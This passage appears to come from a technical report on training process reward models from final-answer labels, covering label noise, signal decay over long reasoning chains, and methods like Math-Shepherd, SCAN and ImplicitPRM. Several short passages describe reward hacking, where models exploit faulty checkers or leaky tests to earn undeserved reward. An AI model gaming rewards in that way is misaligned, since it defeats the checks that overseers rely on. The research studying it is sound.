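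They also removed the answer from each chain and asked a second model to work it out, both with and without the original question. If it gave the same answer both times, they considered the reasoning sufficient on its own. This measure fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On many of the other tasks, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

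Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. Larger models may also depend more on written reasoning when problems are harder. Still, the experiment shows that rewards can raise accuracy without making the written reasoning more relevant to the answer. Yu and colleagues prevented the decline by first training the model on a small set of good reasoning examples, or by rewarding the two measures directly.

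Other studies find narrower improvements. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), training 7-billion-parameter models on final answers generally reduced derivation, copying and arithmetic errors more than training them to imitate worked solutions did. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) finds that RLVR makes neighboring steps fit together better, especially on problems the model could not solve before, but doesn't guarantee that the whole argument is valid. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changes what a model writes without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' theorem, which concerns only how often the model writes sound chains.

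### What mislabeled chains cost a reward model

Two experiments measure how much worse a reward model gets when flawed chains are labeled "correct". In the first, the comparison of chain labels described earlier, Lightman and colleagues found that a large process reward model's whole-chain judgments made better training labels than final-answer checks. They also trained a third series of small reward models on the same solutions, using the large model's judgments of individual steps. They then measured how often the solution each model scored highest among 500 new ones had the right answer.

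The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. The improvement from answer checks to whole-chain judgments shows how much mislabeling chains hurts performance, and the further improvement from whole-chain to step judgments shows how much it helps to know where the mistakes are. Better chain labels therefore closed only part of the gap between final-answer labels and step labels.

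Training on final answers produced the worst test results, which is surprising because the test measured whether final answers were right. This is probably because chains with flawed steps but right answers train the reward model to give high scores to steps that lead to wrong answers on other problems. The experiment didn't test whether any of the models could find the first faulty step.

Jia and colleagues did test this. They started with their 30,000 chains from PRM800K, half of which contained errors. They then replaced 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the correct chains with flawed ones but kept the label "correct". For each version, they trained a model from Qwen3-4B and measured its F1 on ProcessBench:

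| Problem set | None replaced | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced | 20% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.08 | 72.77 | 76.42 | 74.61 | 73.81 |
| MATH | 69.22 | 69.82 | 68.13 | 69.22 | 68.09 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.19 | 54.35 | 54.80 | 55.38 | 53.55 |
| Omni-MATH | 52.76 | 52.76 | 50.33 | 52.02 | 52.35 |
| Average | 64.31 | 62.43 | 62.42 | 62.81 | 61.95 |

The average fell by only 2.36 points, and most of that drop came with the first 5% of noise. The score on GSM8K fell by more than 5 points, then recovered by more than 3 when the noise doubled. A rise that large with more noise suggests that some of the variation comes from chance differences between training runs. Jia and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to this kind of noise.

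The noise was fairly mild, however. At the 20% level, 3,000 flawed chains were labeled "correct" and 15,000 were labeled "incorrect", so a flawed chain was labeled correct only one time in six, while a sound chain always was. The label "correct" therefore multiplied a chain's odds of being sound by 6.

The pattern of the noise matters even more than the amount. Nothing in the procedure selected errors that preserve the right answer, so the mislabeled chains probably contained the same kinds of error as the other flawed chains. The model could then learn from the many correctly labeled examples of each kind. In real final-answer data, the mislabeled chains are exactly those whose errors left the answer unchanged. Suppose the 18,000 flawed chains include 15,000 with arithmetic slips and 3,000 with skipped cases:

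| Kind of error | Chains | Labeled correct, random noise | Labeled correct, systematic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 15,000 | 2,500 (17%) | 0 (0%) |
| Skipped case | 3,000 | 500 (17%) | 3,000 (100%) |

Both versions mislabel 3,000 chains. With random noise, most examples of each error still have the right label, so more data would make the pattern clearer. With systematic noise, every example of a skipped case is labeled "correct". More data would then make the model more likely to accept skipped cases, unless its earlier training or examples of related errors counteracted this. The average F1 could stay high despite this failure if the test contained few such errors.

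Experiments on noisy rewards show the same difference. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems using a checker with errors deliberately built in. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted every response containing a particular word, some models stopped improving early and others lost nearly all their ability to solve the problems, depending on the word. The checker's overall error rate at the start of training didn't predict which would happen.

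Systematic mistakes don't always have such large effects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on programming tasks whose tests accept some incorrect programs. Training didn't increase the overall share of accepted programs that were incorrect. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on certain tasks the researchers could identify in advance by analyzing the code.

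A reward model trained on a fixed set of chains can't affect which chains are in that set, so systematic noise would more likely make it miss certain kinds of error than cause a collapse. That could change if another model learned from its scores, because the second model could then earn high rewards by making those errors. An experiment could test for them by keeping Jia and colleagues' 3,000 replacements but choosing only chains whose errors preserved the right answer, then reporting F1 separately for each kind of error.

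## Does a final answer say less about early steps in a long chain?

A final answer usually carries less information about an early step than about a late one, because the model writes more after an early step, and any of that later reasoning can change the answer. The model may make a new mistake after a sound step or recover from a faulty one.

### A two-state model

The state of a chain is *sound* if continuing without further mistakes would give the right answer, and *flawed* otherwise. Suppose each step makes a sound state flawed with probability p and repairs a flawed state with probability q. A repair can be a correction that the model writes down or a second error that cancels the first. The final answer is right exactly when the last state is sound.

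Let S(k) and F(k) be the success probabilities from a sound and a flawed state with k steps left. Considering what the next step can do gives

S(k) = (1 − p) × S(k − 1) + p × F(k − 1),

F(k) = q × S(k − 1) + (1 − q) × F(k − 1).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

S(k) − F(k) = (1 − p − q) × [S(k − 1) − F(k − 1)].

With no steps left, S is 1 and F is 0. The difference after k steps is therefore (1 − p − q)ᵏ.

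The table below uses p = 0.02 and q = 0.08, so the difference shrinks by 10% at each step. The last column gives the estimated number of continuations a learner needs to become 95% confident that a sound prefix is sound, if it starts from even odds and knows both success probabilities.

| Steps left | V if sound | V if flawed | Difference | Continuations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.080 | 0.900 | 2 |
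| 20 | 0.824 | 0.703 | 0.122 | 75 |
| 40 | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.015 | 4,400 |
| 60 | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.002 | 290,000 |

Both probabilities approach q/(p + q) = 0.8, one from above and the other from below. Given unlimited data, a learner that knew to use a cutoff of exactly 0.8 could therefore separate sound from flawed states at any length. But the data required grow exponentially with the number of steps left.

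Without repair (q = 0), a flawed state never leads to a right answer, and a sound one with k steps left succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If 1% of steps go wrong, a sound prefix with 100 steps left has V = 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If 10% go wrong, a sound prefix with 50 steps left has V = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The coverage constant γ cannot exceed the lowest V of any sound prefix, so it shrinks as chains get longer.

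In this case a right answer still shows that every step is sound, including the first. But right answers become rare, and wrong ones provide almost no evidence of whether a prefix is flawed. With V = 0.005, a wrong answer is certain after a flawed prefix and 99.5% likely after a sound one. A learner would need about 580 continuations from the sound prefix to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, compared with 7 when V is 0.37.

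How much length matters depends on the model's error rate. A model that makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 still reaches the right answer about 90% of the time if its steps so far are correct and 100 remain.

### The critical horizon

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves a similar result for chains with any number of states. The states describe the content of the reasoning, so two phrasings of the same equation count as one state. Emadi assumes that the next state depends only on the current one.

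The proof measures the difference between two probability distributions P and Q by their *χ²-divergence*, the sum of (P(z) − Q(z))²/Q(z) over all states z. The *contraction coefficient* η is the largest fraction of this divergence that can remain after one step. It is 1 if different states always lead to different next states, and 0 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one. In a two-state model with p = q, η is (1 − 2p)², the square of the factor by which the difference in V shrinks. The square reflects that detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many samples. Without repair, η is 1 − p.

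Now compare two hypotheses about step t of a chain with H steps. Under one the step is sound, and under the other it is faulty. Let Δ² be the χ²-divergence between the states that the two hypotheses produce right after the step. By the time the chain reaches its answer, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² of the divergence remains. Emadi's *Signal Decay Bound* follows from this. When the remaining divergence is at most 1, any test that looks only at final answers needs at least

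n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

of them, where ε is the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss.

Solving for the distance gives the *critical horizon*, the farthest a step can be from the answer before n final answers become too few to judge it:

H − t ≤ ln(nΔ²/(1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η).

If we ignore the small ε term, a million final answers with Δ² = 0.1 give a limit of about 110 steps when η is 0.9 and about 32 when η is 0.7. In a symmetric two-state model, these values of η correspond to switching states on about 2.6% and 8% of steps. Doubling the number of answers adds fewer than seven steps, even at η = 0.9.

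The formula is sensitive to η, which Emadi did not measure for a language model. The value of 0.7 matches an invented example with three states, "on track", "minor error" and "fatal error". Emadi also tested the decay and the horizon on artificial chains. In one test, the formula predicted a limit of about 26 steps, and a simple classifier fell to chance at about 23. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how far back final answers are useful in real reasoning.

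The result helps explain why, in reinforcement learning, networks that learn V from final outcomes sometimes give nearly the same value to every early step. Emadi argues that this can be the best possible prediction. In the two-state example with 60 steps left, the true values are 0.800 and 0.799, so a network that outputs 0.8 for both has learned V almost perfectly but still can't identify the faulty step.

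If a person or a program labels the reasoning as sound or unsound partway through a chain, the evidence about earlier steps has to survive only until that check. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best when every step has the same η. For a 100-step chain with a horizon of 32, the formula gives a minimum of three checks, at steps 25, 50 and 75.

### Repeated attempts at the same problem

A researcher can also collect more final answers by having the model finish the same chain many times. Emadi shows that this helps less if the outcomes are correlated. If any two of W attempts have correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

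W / (1 + (W − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, even 500 attempts are worth fewer than five independent ones, because whatever the attempts have in common affects all of them and doesn't average out.

Emadi measured the correlation in practice by generating up to 16 solutions to each of a set of GSM8K problems. The correlation was about 0.49, and 16 solutions gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

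But this figure doesn't apply to estimating V for a single prefix. If the model samples each continuation separately, the outcomes are independent once the prefix is fixed, as Emadi assumes, so sixteen continuations give sixteen independent samples. A correlation of 0.49 can arise because some problems are easier than others. For example, if half the problems have V = 0.85 and the other half have V = 0.15, outcomes from the same problem have a correlation of exactly 0.49 across the collection, even with independent sampling.

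The correlation does matter for questions about many problems, such as whether a certain kind of step tends to cause failure. For these, sixteen attempts at one problem are a poor substitute for one attempt at each of sixteen problems. For a single prefix, more attempts do not remove the exponential decay. Sixteen times as many independent outcomes extend the horizon by about 26 steps when η is 0.9, and by about 8 when it is 0.7.

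### What changes when the learner reads the chain

The learner in Emadi's setting can read the whole chain, but the bound covers only tests based on final answers. Emadi justifies this restriction by arguing that, without step labels, the final answer is the only evidence of whether a step is correct. The bound applies to Math-Shepherd's labels because they come from counting correct final answers.

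A reward model trained on many chains can do better, because the same mistake may occur at different distances from the answer. Suppose "8 × 12 = 80" appears 60 steps before the end of one chain and one step before the end of another. With the numbers in the table, judging the first occurrence would take about 290,000 continuations, while judging the second would take only two. A model that treats the two lines as the same mistake can use what it learns from the second to judge the first.

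Some mistakes, such as misreading the question, occur only at the beginning of a chain. Short problems may provide the evidence about these mistakes that long problems lack, since even the first step of a three-step problem is close to the answer. Whether the model can apply what it learns from short problems to long ones depends on its features, as it does for any prefix that rarely recurs.

The steps in between can also serve as evidence. If the learner can already recognize flawed states near the end of a chain, it can judge an earlier step by the state that follows instead of by the final answer. In the two-state example, the next state is sound 98% of the time after a sound state and 8% of the time after a flawed one, so it is as informative as the final answer is when one step remains. The learner can then work backward through the chain. Reinforcement learning uses a related technique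 when it trains a value function on the function's own estimate for the next step.

This removes the exponential decay only if the learner can recognize the states from the text. Errors in recognizing late states would also cause errors in judging earlier ones. If a solution misreads the question, every later line may still follow correctly from the one before, so a learner that ignores the question would miss the error.

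The assumption that all mistakes fade at the same rate is also unrealistic. The model may soon correct an arithmetic slip when a later number looks odd, but if it misreads the question, it may solve the wrong problem to the end. For such a misreading, q is close to 0, and the early mistake affects the answer about as strongly as a late one. The final answer may then provide more information about a serious early error than about a trivial late one.

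### Learning a good policy from outcomes

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the length of the chain. Emadi's result might seem to contradict this earlier theorem, which holds under a condition on the data.

They study reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset. In each state s, a *policy* chooses an action a, which earns a reward r(s, a). With step labels the learner sees every reward, and with outcome labels it sees only their total,

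R = r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H).

Their learner fits a reward function from a known class by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and observed total rewards. It then uses the fitted function to fill in the missing step rewards and runs any ordinary algorithm that needs them.

The condition concerns *coverage*, whether the data contain the situations that a new policy would encounter. For each state and action, divide the probability that the new policy reaches it by the probability that the policy behind the data did. The largest of these ratios is the *state-action concentrability* C. If the total reward is always between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of the new policy is at most of order

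H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n),

where n is the number of chains, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For fixed C, doubling the length multiplies the required data by eight. In Emadi's bound, doubling the distance to the answer roughly squares it.

A more obvious approach would require the data to cover whole chains. Suppose each of 20 steps has two possible actions, the data come from random choices, and the new policy always makes the same choice. The new policy is certain to produce its sequence, while random choices produce it with probability 1 in 2²⁰, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about a million. The ratio for single actions is only 2 if the current state doesn't record earlier choices.

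The fitted reward function can overestimate one step and underestimate another, so that the errors cancel and the predicted total is still correct. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie address this problem using the fact that different chains pass through the same states. If the error accumulated before a shared state varied a lot from chain to chain, later steps couldn't cancel it every time, and some totals would be wrong. Errors that do cancel in every chain through a state also cancel for a new policy that passes through it.

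The theorem's guarantee therefore applies to a policy's total reward, not to the reward of each step. A fitted function can help choose policies and still credit the wrong steps.

#### Coverage in a language model

Two features of reasoning chains limit what the theorem implies for process reward models. The first is that a single faulty step can ruin an answer, whereas the theorem assumes that rewards add up across steps. A final-answer label can still fit the additive formula if the last step gets the whole reward and the others get zero, but the fitted function is then an outcome reward model and cannot locate the first error.

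The other is that chains of text rarely share states. If the state is everything written so far, the last state contains the whole chain. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that covering states then essentially means covering chains. Their bound stays small only if the learner can treat different texts as the same state, for example because they establish the same facts.

Emadi explains the apparent conflict by noting that C can grow exponentially with the chain's length. This is right when faulty steps are never repaired. Suppose a model writes a sound step 90% of the time and the new policy always does. After 50 steps, the new policy is about 194 times (1/0.9⁵⁰) as likely as the model to be in the sound state. Both learning a good policy and judging an early step then require much more data.

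With repair, coverage can stay good even as the signal disappears. In the example with p = 0.02 and q = 0.08, a chain that starts sound has at least an 80% chance of being in a sound state at every step, and from a sound state it has a 98% chance of taking a sound step. For a policy that always writes sound steps, C is therefore at most 1/(0.8 × 0.98), or about 1.28, however long the chain is. But the difference in V caused by an early mistake shrinks as 0.9ᵏ.

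The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. If the model usually repairs early mistakes, a single one has little effect on how often it reaches right answers. Missing that mistake therefore does little harm when the goal is to learn a good policy, but it is a failure for a process reward model that is supposed to find the first error.

### Later limits on learning from outcomes

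For additive rewards, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how many more chains are needed when step labels are missing. If each chain has H steps, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the data has good coverage, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² chains with outcome labels. The known lower bound with step labels is H³/ε². The extra factor of H is unavoidable even when there are only two actions per step and states change deterministically.

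But additive scores fit reasoning poorly. Emadi checked 50 chains on GSM8K problems with a program that tested whether the arithmetic was consistent. In eight chains, at least 80% of the steps passed but the final answer was wrong. Every step passed in six of those eight. The program couldn't detect a badly set up problem or a wrongly extracted answer, so these figures are only illustrative.

If success requires every step to be right, the total becomes a product. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need on the order of 2ᴴ chains, even though C is at most 2. The problem resembles a lock with H two-way switches that opens only when all of them are set correctly. With 20 switches, random settings open the lock about once in a million tries, and failed tries give almost no information about any individual switch.

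The lock also shows the difference between two meanings of coverage. Each correct switch setting appears in half the data, so coverage in the reinforcement learning sense is excellent. But a correct setting almost never appears in an attempt that opens the lock, so γ is tiny.

Ren and Xie measure this loss of information with a coefficient κ, which compares pairs of possible step-reward assignments. For each pair, they sum the average squared differences between the step rewards and divide by the average squared difference between the outcomes. κ is the largest of these ratios. If two different assignments predict identical outcomes, κ is infinite and the data can't identify the step rewards. For the lock with randomly set switches, κ is finite but grows at least as fast as 2ᴴ. Ren and Xie show that the amount of data required grows only polynomially when κ and a second coefficient, which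 describes how rewards combine from step to step, are suitably bounded.

Learning from outcomes can require exponentially many attempts even when the chain is short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data. It finds that outcome labels are almost as good as step labels under a coverage condition, but it also constructs a two-step problem in which they are far worse. If d numbers describe each choice in that problem, learning takes about d²/ε² attempts with step rewards, but a number exponential in d with outcomes. The difficulty comes from the shape of the reward function, since a signal can weaken only a little over two steps.

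A yes-or-no label can also lose information when it is a noisy function of a total score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), a chain is divided into m segments and the learner gets one label for each. The probability of a "yes" follows an S-shaped curve in the segment's total score. The curve is nearly flat at high totals, so changing one step there hardly affects the label. The lower bound on the learner's losses includes the factor exp(H × r_max/(2m)), where H is the number of steps and r_max is the largest reward for a step. With 20 steps and r_max = 1, this factor is about 22,000 for a single label and about 12 for four labels.

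Training can fail on long chains even when the outcomes contain enough information. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that learns from final rewards alone. Beyond a certain chain length, the initial training updates become exponentially small, even when the model receives a reward. This obstacle applies to one training method from one kind of starting point, so unlike the lock, it doesn't rule out learning from the same outcomes in another way.

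## How do existing training methods turn a final answer into blame for steps?

Methods that train a process reward model on final answers differ mainly in the formula that connects step scores to the answer. Some use each prefix separately to predict whether the answer is right. Others combine a chain's step scores into one number and compare it with the answer. In the formulas below, R is 1 if a chain reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and a high score means a step looks sound.

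### Copying the answer onto every step

Cobbe and colleagues gave every token of a solution the same label R and trained a verifier to predict it. With unlimited data, a fraction V(x) of the copies of a prefix x have R = 1, so a score of r has an average loss of

−V(x) log r − (1 − V(x)) log(1 − r).

This is lowest when r = V(x), so label copying estimates V without assuming anything about how steps produce outcomes. As shown earlier, V can at best rank prefixes and doesn't supply a cutoff.

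Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that scores only complete solutions. The token-level verifier learned more slowly, since predicting the outcome from a partial solution is harder, but it ended up better at picking correct solutions. They suggest that predicting V throughout a solution encourages a model to judge the reasoning instead of memorizing answers. But they also suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics, because a small verifier worked much better with a large solution-writing model than a large verifier did with a small one. Accuracy also started to fall when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

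Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model in the same way, with one prediction after each step. They compared its predictions with human labels of whether the solution was error-free up to that step, covering 913 steps in 162 solutions. Surprisingly, the predictions matched the human labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels, the kind used in training, only 77% of the time.

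An accurate estimate of V could produce this pattern. Suppose a six-step solution first goes wrong at step 5. Its final-answer label marks all six steps as wrong, while the human labels mark the first four as correct and the last two as wrong. If V is above 0.5 for the first four prefixes and below 0.5 for the last two, a model with the correct values of V will match the human labels on all six steps. It will match the final-answer label on only two, because the mistake at step 5 can't be predicted from the first four steps.

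The choice of problems may have widened the gap. For the training annotations, the team selected problems on which their model's most common answer was wrong, and they report using the same procedure for the validation set. On such problems, mistakes often come after correct early steps, which lowers agreement with final answers but not with step labels.

Neither explanation applies to the last step, when the answer is already in the model's input. At that step, the two kinds of label differ only for chains that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The model's predictions still matched the human labels more often than the answer-based ones, so it must have rejected more than half of those chains, even though its training labels marked such chains as correct. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the model than computing the answer internally.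 A kind of step that usually leads to wrong answers would then get a low score even in a chain with the right answer.

This result rests on only 162 last steps, so a few chains could account for it. But the team also used the outcome reward model to choose among 96 solutions per problem. Among the chosen solutions with right answers, 4.4% contained reasoning errors, compared with 11.4% under majority voting and 3.5% with a reward model trained on step labels. These rates are imprecise because annotators often disagreed, but the improvement over majority voting is large.

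Uesato and colleagues warn that the finding may depend on flawed steps rarely leading to right answers, as on GSM8K. On harder problems, outcome reward models score steps much less reliably. Zhang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model to score every prefix in ProcessBench. Its average F1 was 38.9, higher than that of several process reward models but well below the 56.5 of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels.

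### Sampling continuations

An ordinary training set has only one continuation of most prefixes. Monte Carlo methods generate more, usually called *rollouts*. *Math-Shepherd* used a 7-billion-parameter model to continue each prefix eight times. If k of K rollouts reach the right answer, the two common labels are

soft label = k/K,

hard label = 1 if k is at least 1, and 0 otherwise.

The soft label estimates V. The hard label marks a prefix as sound if any rollout from it succeeds. This would be correct if flawed prefixes never succeeded and sound ones succeeded often enough that eight attempts would include a success. *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels for training, named "has potential" and "no potential".

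With eight rollouts, a prefix passes with probability 1 − (1 − V)⁸. A flawed prefix with V = 0.2 passes 83% of the time, and a sound one with V = 0.05, as in the earlier example, fails 66% of the time. Using 32 rollouts lowers the sound prefix's failure rate to 19% but raises the flawed prefix's pass rate to 99.9%.

Small error rates also add up along a chain. Suppose a chain has nine sound steps before a right answer, and V is 0.3 at each step. All eight rollouts from a given step then have about a 6% chance of failing, so the rule has a 41% chance of marking at least one of the nine steps as an error.

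The method takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step chain needs 80 rollouts. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes how Luo and colleagues replaced the repeated rollouts with a tree search. Their method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to look for the first prefix from which every rollout fails, so it checks about four prefixes of a ten-step chain instead of ten. This works only if rollouts also fail from every later prefix. If every rollout from a sound prefix fails by chance, the search never examines the later steps.

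#### Rollouts, judges and people

The survey reports that OmegaPRM's labels outperformed human annotation for mathematical problem solving. For rollout labels in general, the answer depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of rollout and judge labels, described earlier, also included a model trained on PRM800K's human labels:

| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
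|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors and worst at picking answers, though the differences in picking answers were small. The model trained on rollout labels did best on grade-school problems, where V is high for most sound prefixes. On Omni-MATH, it approved only 54.4% of error-free chains, compared with 86.3% for the model trained on human labels. This gap would be expected if rollouts often fail from sound steps on hard problems.

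The opposite error occurs in chains that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on *Math-Shepherd*'s data, and it found the first error in 1.2% of such chains from Omni-MATH. The same base model trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%.

When Zhang and colleagues tried higher cutoffs, performance got worse on both tests, and accepting a prefix if any rollout succeeded worked best. A higher cutoff makes it harder for flawed prefixes to pass, but it also rejects more sound prefixes on hard problems, and the second effect apparently outweighed the first.

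It helped to keep a chain only if the rollouts and a 72-billion-parameter judge placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 chains remained, and a model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. A model trained on 1.5 million chains filtered this way reached an average F1 of 73.5, higher than the judge's 61.2. Rollouts can therefore be useful alongside a judge, but the judge's knowledge of mathematics doesn't come from these final answers.

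Rollout scores also need to be combined differently when they are used to rate a whole chain. Multiplying step scores makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. But V already takes the rest of the chain into account, so multiplying its values counts the same risks repeatedly. If V rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 1 over a sound chain, the product is only 0.32. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for models trained on rollouts, but using that score alone in effect turns them into outcome reward models.

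#### Correcting rollout labels

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied when rollouts put the first error in the wrong place. They had four small Qwen and Llama models continue reasoning chains from ProcessBench, and measured how often each model solved a problem from scratch, which they called its *self-confidence* on that problem. On problems with low self-confidence, rollouts often placed the error too early, because the model failed even from sound steps. On problems with high self-confidence, the more capable Qwen model tended to place the error too late, because it could still reach the right answer from a few steps past a mistake. The predicted position on those problems was usually close to the true one.

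SCAN therefore uses problems on which the model has high self-confidence, and softens the labels just before the predicted error. If v is the share of successful rollouts from a step and C is the model's self-confidence on the problem, the label is

min(v/C, 1)

for the two steps before the first step with v = 0. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. Suppose C is 0.8 and four steps have v = 7/8, 6/8, 2/8 and 0. Their labels are 1, 0.94, 0.31 and 0. The third step, where V drops sharply, now gets a low label instead of a full pass.

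Dividing by C makes labels from strong and weak models more comparable, but it can't distinguish a faulty step from a sound one that leads to a harder method.

With 197,000 examples and no model larger than 7 billion parameters, SCAN reached an average F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 from PRM800K. The 39.2-point gain in the abstract is over an untrained model used as a judge, not over ordinary rollout labels. SCAN did better than PRM800K on GSM8K and MATH but worse on OlympiadBench, where it classified only 47.8% of error-free chains correctly, compared with 87.3% for PRM800K. To save computation, SCAN also labels right-answer chains on high-confidence problems as error-free without checking their steps, so a flaw that reliably preserves the answer is labeled as sound reasoning in the training data.

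*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* addresses the two kinds of mistake separately. It first uses a language model to look for rollouts that succeed only because they correct the step being labeled, and counts them as failures. This raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3.

The team then trains a reward model and compares its scores with the labels. Where a score differs from its label by more than a threshold, the team replaces the label with the score, then retrains the model. Three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, raised F1 to 57.4.

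The relabeling rounds use no new final answers, so the improvement must come from how the model generalizes. If most copies of a calculation are labeled "sound" and a few aren't because of unlucky rollouts, the model's scores will correct the exceptions. They won't correct systematic noise, where the same mistake is consistently labeled "sound", because the model learns to score that mistake as sound too.

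### Adding up step scores

Instead of labeling prefixes, a method can give each step a score and train the total to predict the final answer:

total = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

This leaves the individual scores undetermined. For every unfinished prefix x, we can choose any number f(x), add it to the score of the step that completes x, and subtract it from the score of every possible next step. Any chain that passes through x gains f(x) and loses it at the next step, so no chain's total changes.

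For the cookie chain that ends in 5, the scores (0, −3, 0), (0, 0, −3) and (−1, −1, −1) all add up to −3. The first set puts all the blame on the multiplication, the second puts it all on the division, and the third splits it equally among the three lines. Other continuations of the same prefix don't help distinguish these sets, because shifting blame between steps changes the later scores in those continuations as well.

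Suppose two sets of step scores give every chain the same total. For each prefix x, let f(x) be the difference between their running totals up to x. Then f is zero at the start and end of every chain, and the two scores for any step differ by the change in f over that step. Totals therefore determine step scores exactly up to shifts of this kind.

In reinforcement learning, shifts like these are called *potential-based shaping*, and Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that they don't change which policies are optimal.

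#### What the log-ratio form adds

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use a particular kind of sum. Their method, ImplicitPRM, trains a language model π and compares it with a fixed reference model π_ref. The score of a step is

r_t = β log [π(s_t | q, s₁, …, s_{t−1}) / π_ref(s_t | q, s₁, …, s_{t−1})],

where β is a constant. A language model's probability for a chain is the product of its probabilities for the steps, so these scores add up to the same log-ratio for the whole chain. Training needs only final-answer labels, and the step scores come free.

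With this form, only one set of step scores fits the totals, because the probabilities that π gives to all possible next steps at each prefix must sum to 1. Subtracting f(x) from the score of every next step would multiply those probabilities by e^(−f(x)/β), so they would sum to 1 only if f(x) were zero.

To see which one, add up the probabilities that π gives to every completion of a prefix x. The running total at x is then

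r₁ + … + r_t = β log E[exp(total/β) | x],

where E is the average over the reference model's completions of x. If all right-answer chains have one total and all wrong-answer chains have a lower one, this quantity depends only on V and rises with it. A step's score is then the amount by which the step changes a function of the reference model's V.

Take the cookie chain again, with V = 0.8 before the first line and 0.9, 0.2 and 0 after the three lines. Set β to 1, and let right-answer chains have a total of log 1.2 and wrong-answer chains log 0.2. These totals meet the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, since 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. The running total is log(0.2 + V), which gives:

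| Line | V after the line | Step score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 0.9 | +0.10 |
| 2. 8 × 12 = 80 | 0.2 | −1.01 |
| 3. 80 ÷ 16 = 5 | 0 | −0.69 |

The faulty line gets the largest penalty, but the correct division also gets a large one because the model can no longer fix the mistake after that step. The log-ratio form resolves the ambiguity by tying the scores to V, but it doesn't determine which steps are valid.

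It also makes scores hard to compare across problems. If the reference model solves a problem with probability V₀, the average total score of its right-answer chains can't exceed β log(1/V₀). That limit is 0.01β when V₀ is 99% and 4.6β when V₀ is 1%, so a cutoff that works for one problem may fail on another.

Yuan and colleagues found that also training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no further improvement. This makes sense if both methods extract the same quantity, V, from final answers. Zhang and colleagues report an average F1 of about 31 on ProcessBench for two models trained with the ImplicitPRM approach. On GSM8K, these models classified fewer than half of the error-free chains as correct. The differences in scale between problems may be part of the reason, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

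PRIME applies the same idea during reinforcement learning. It derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on chains that the current policy generates (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). This keeps the reward model from relying on outdated chains as the policy improves, but its scores mean the same thing as ImplicitPRM's.

### Multiplying step scores

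Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, use a product. They define a *wrong state* as one from which the chain can no longer reach the right answer. Let h_t be the probability that the chain enters a wrong state at step t, given that it hasn't done so before. Then

Pr(right answer) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

If every h_t is 0 or 1, this is the standard assumption. They call the method Conditional Reward Modeling.

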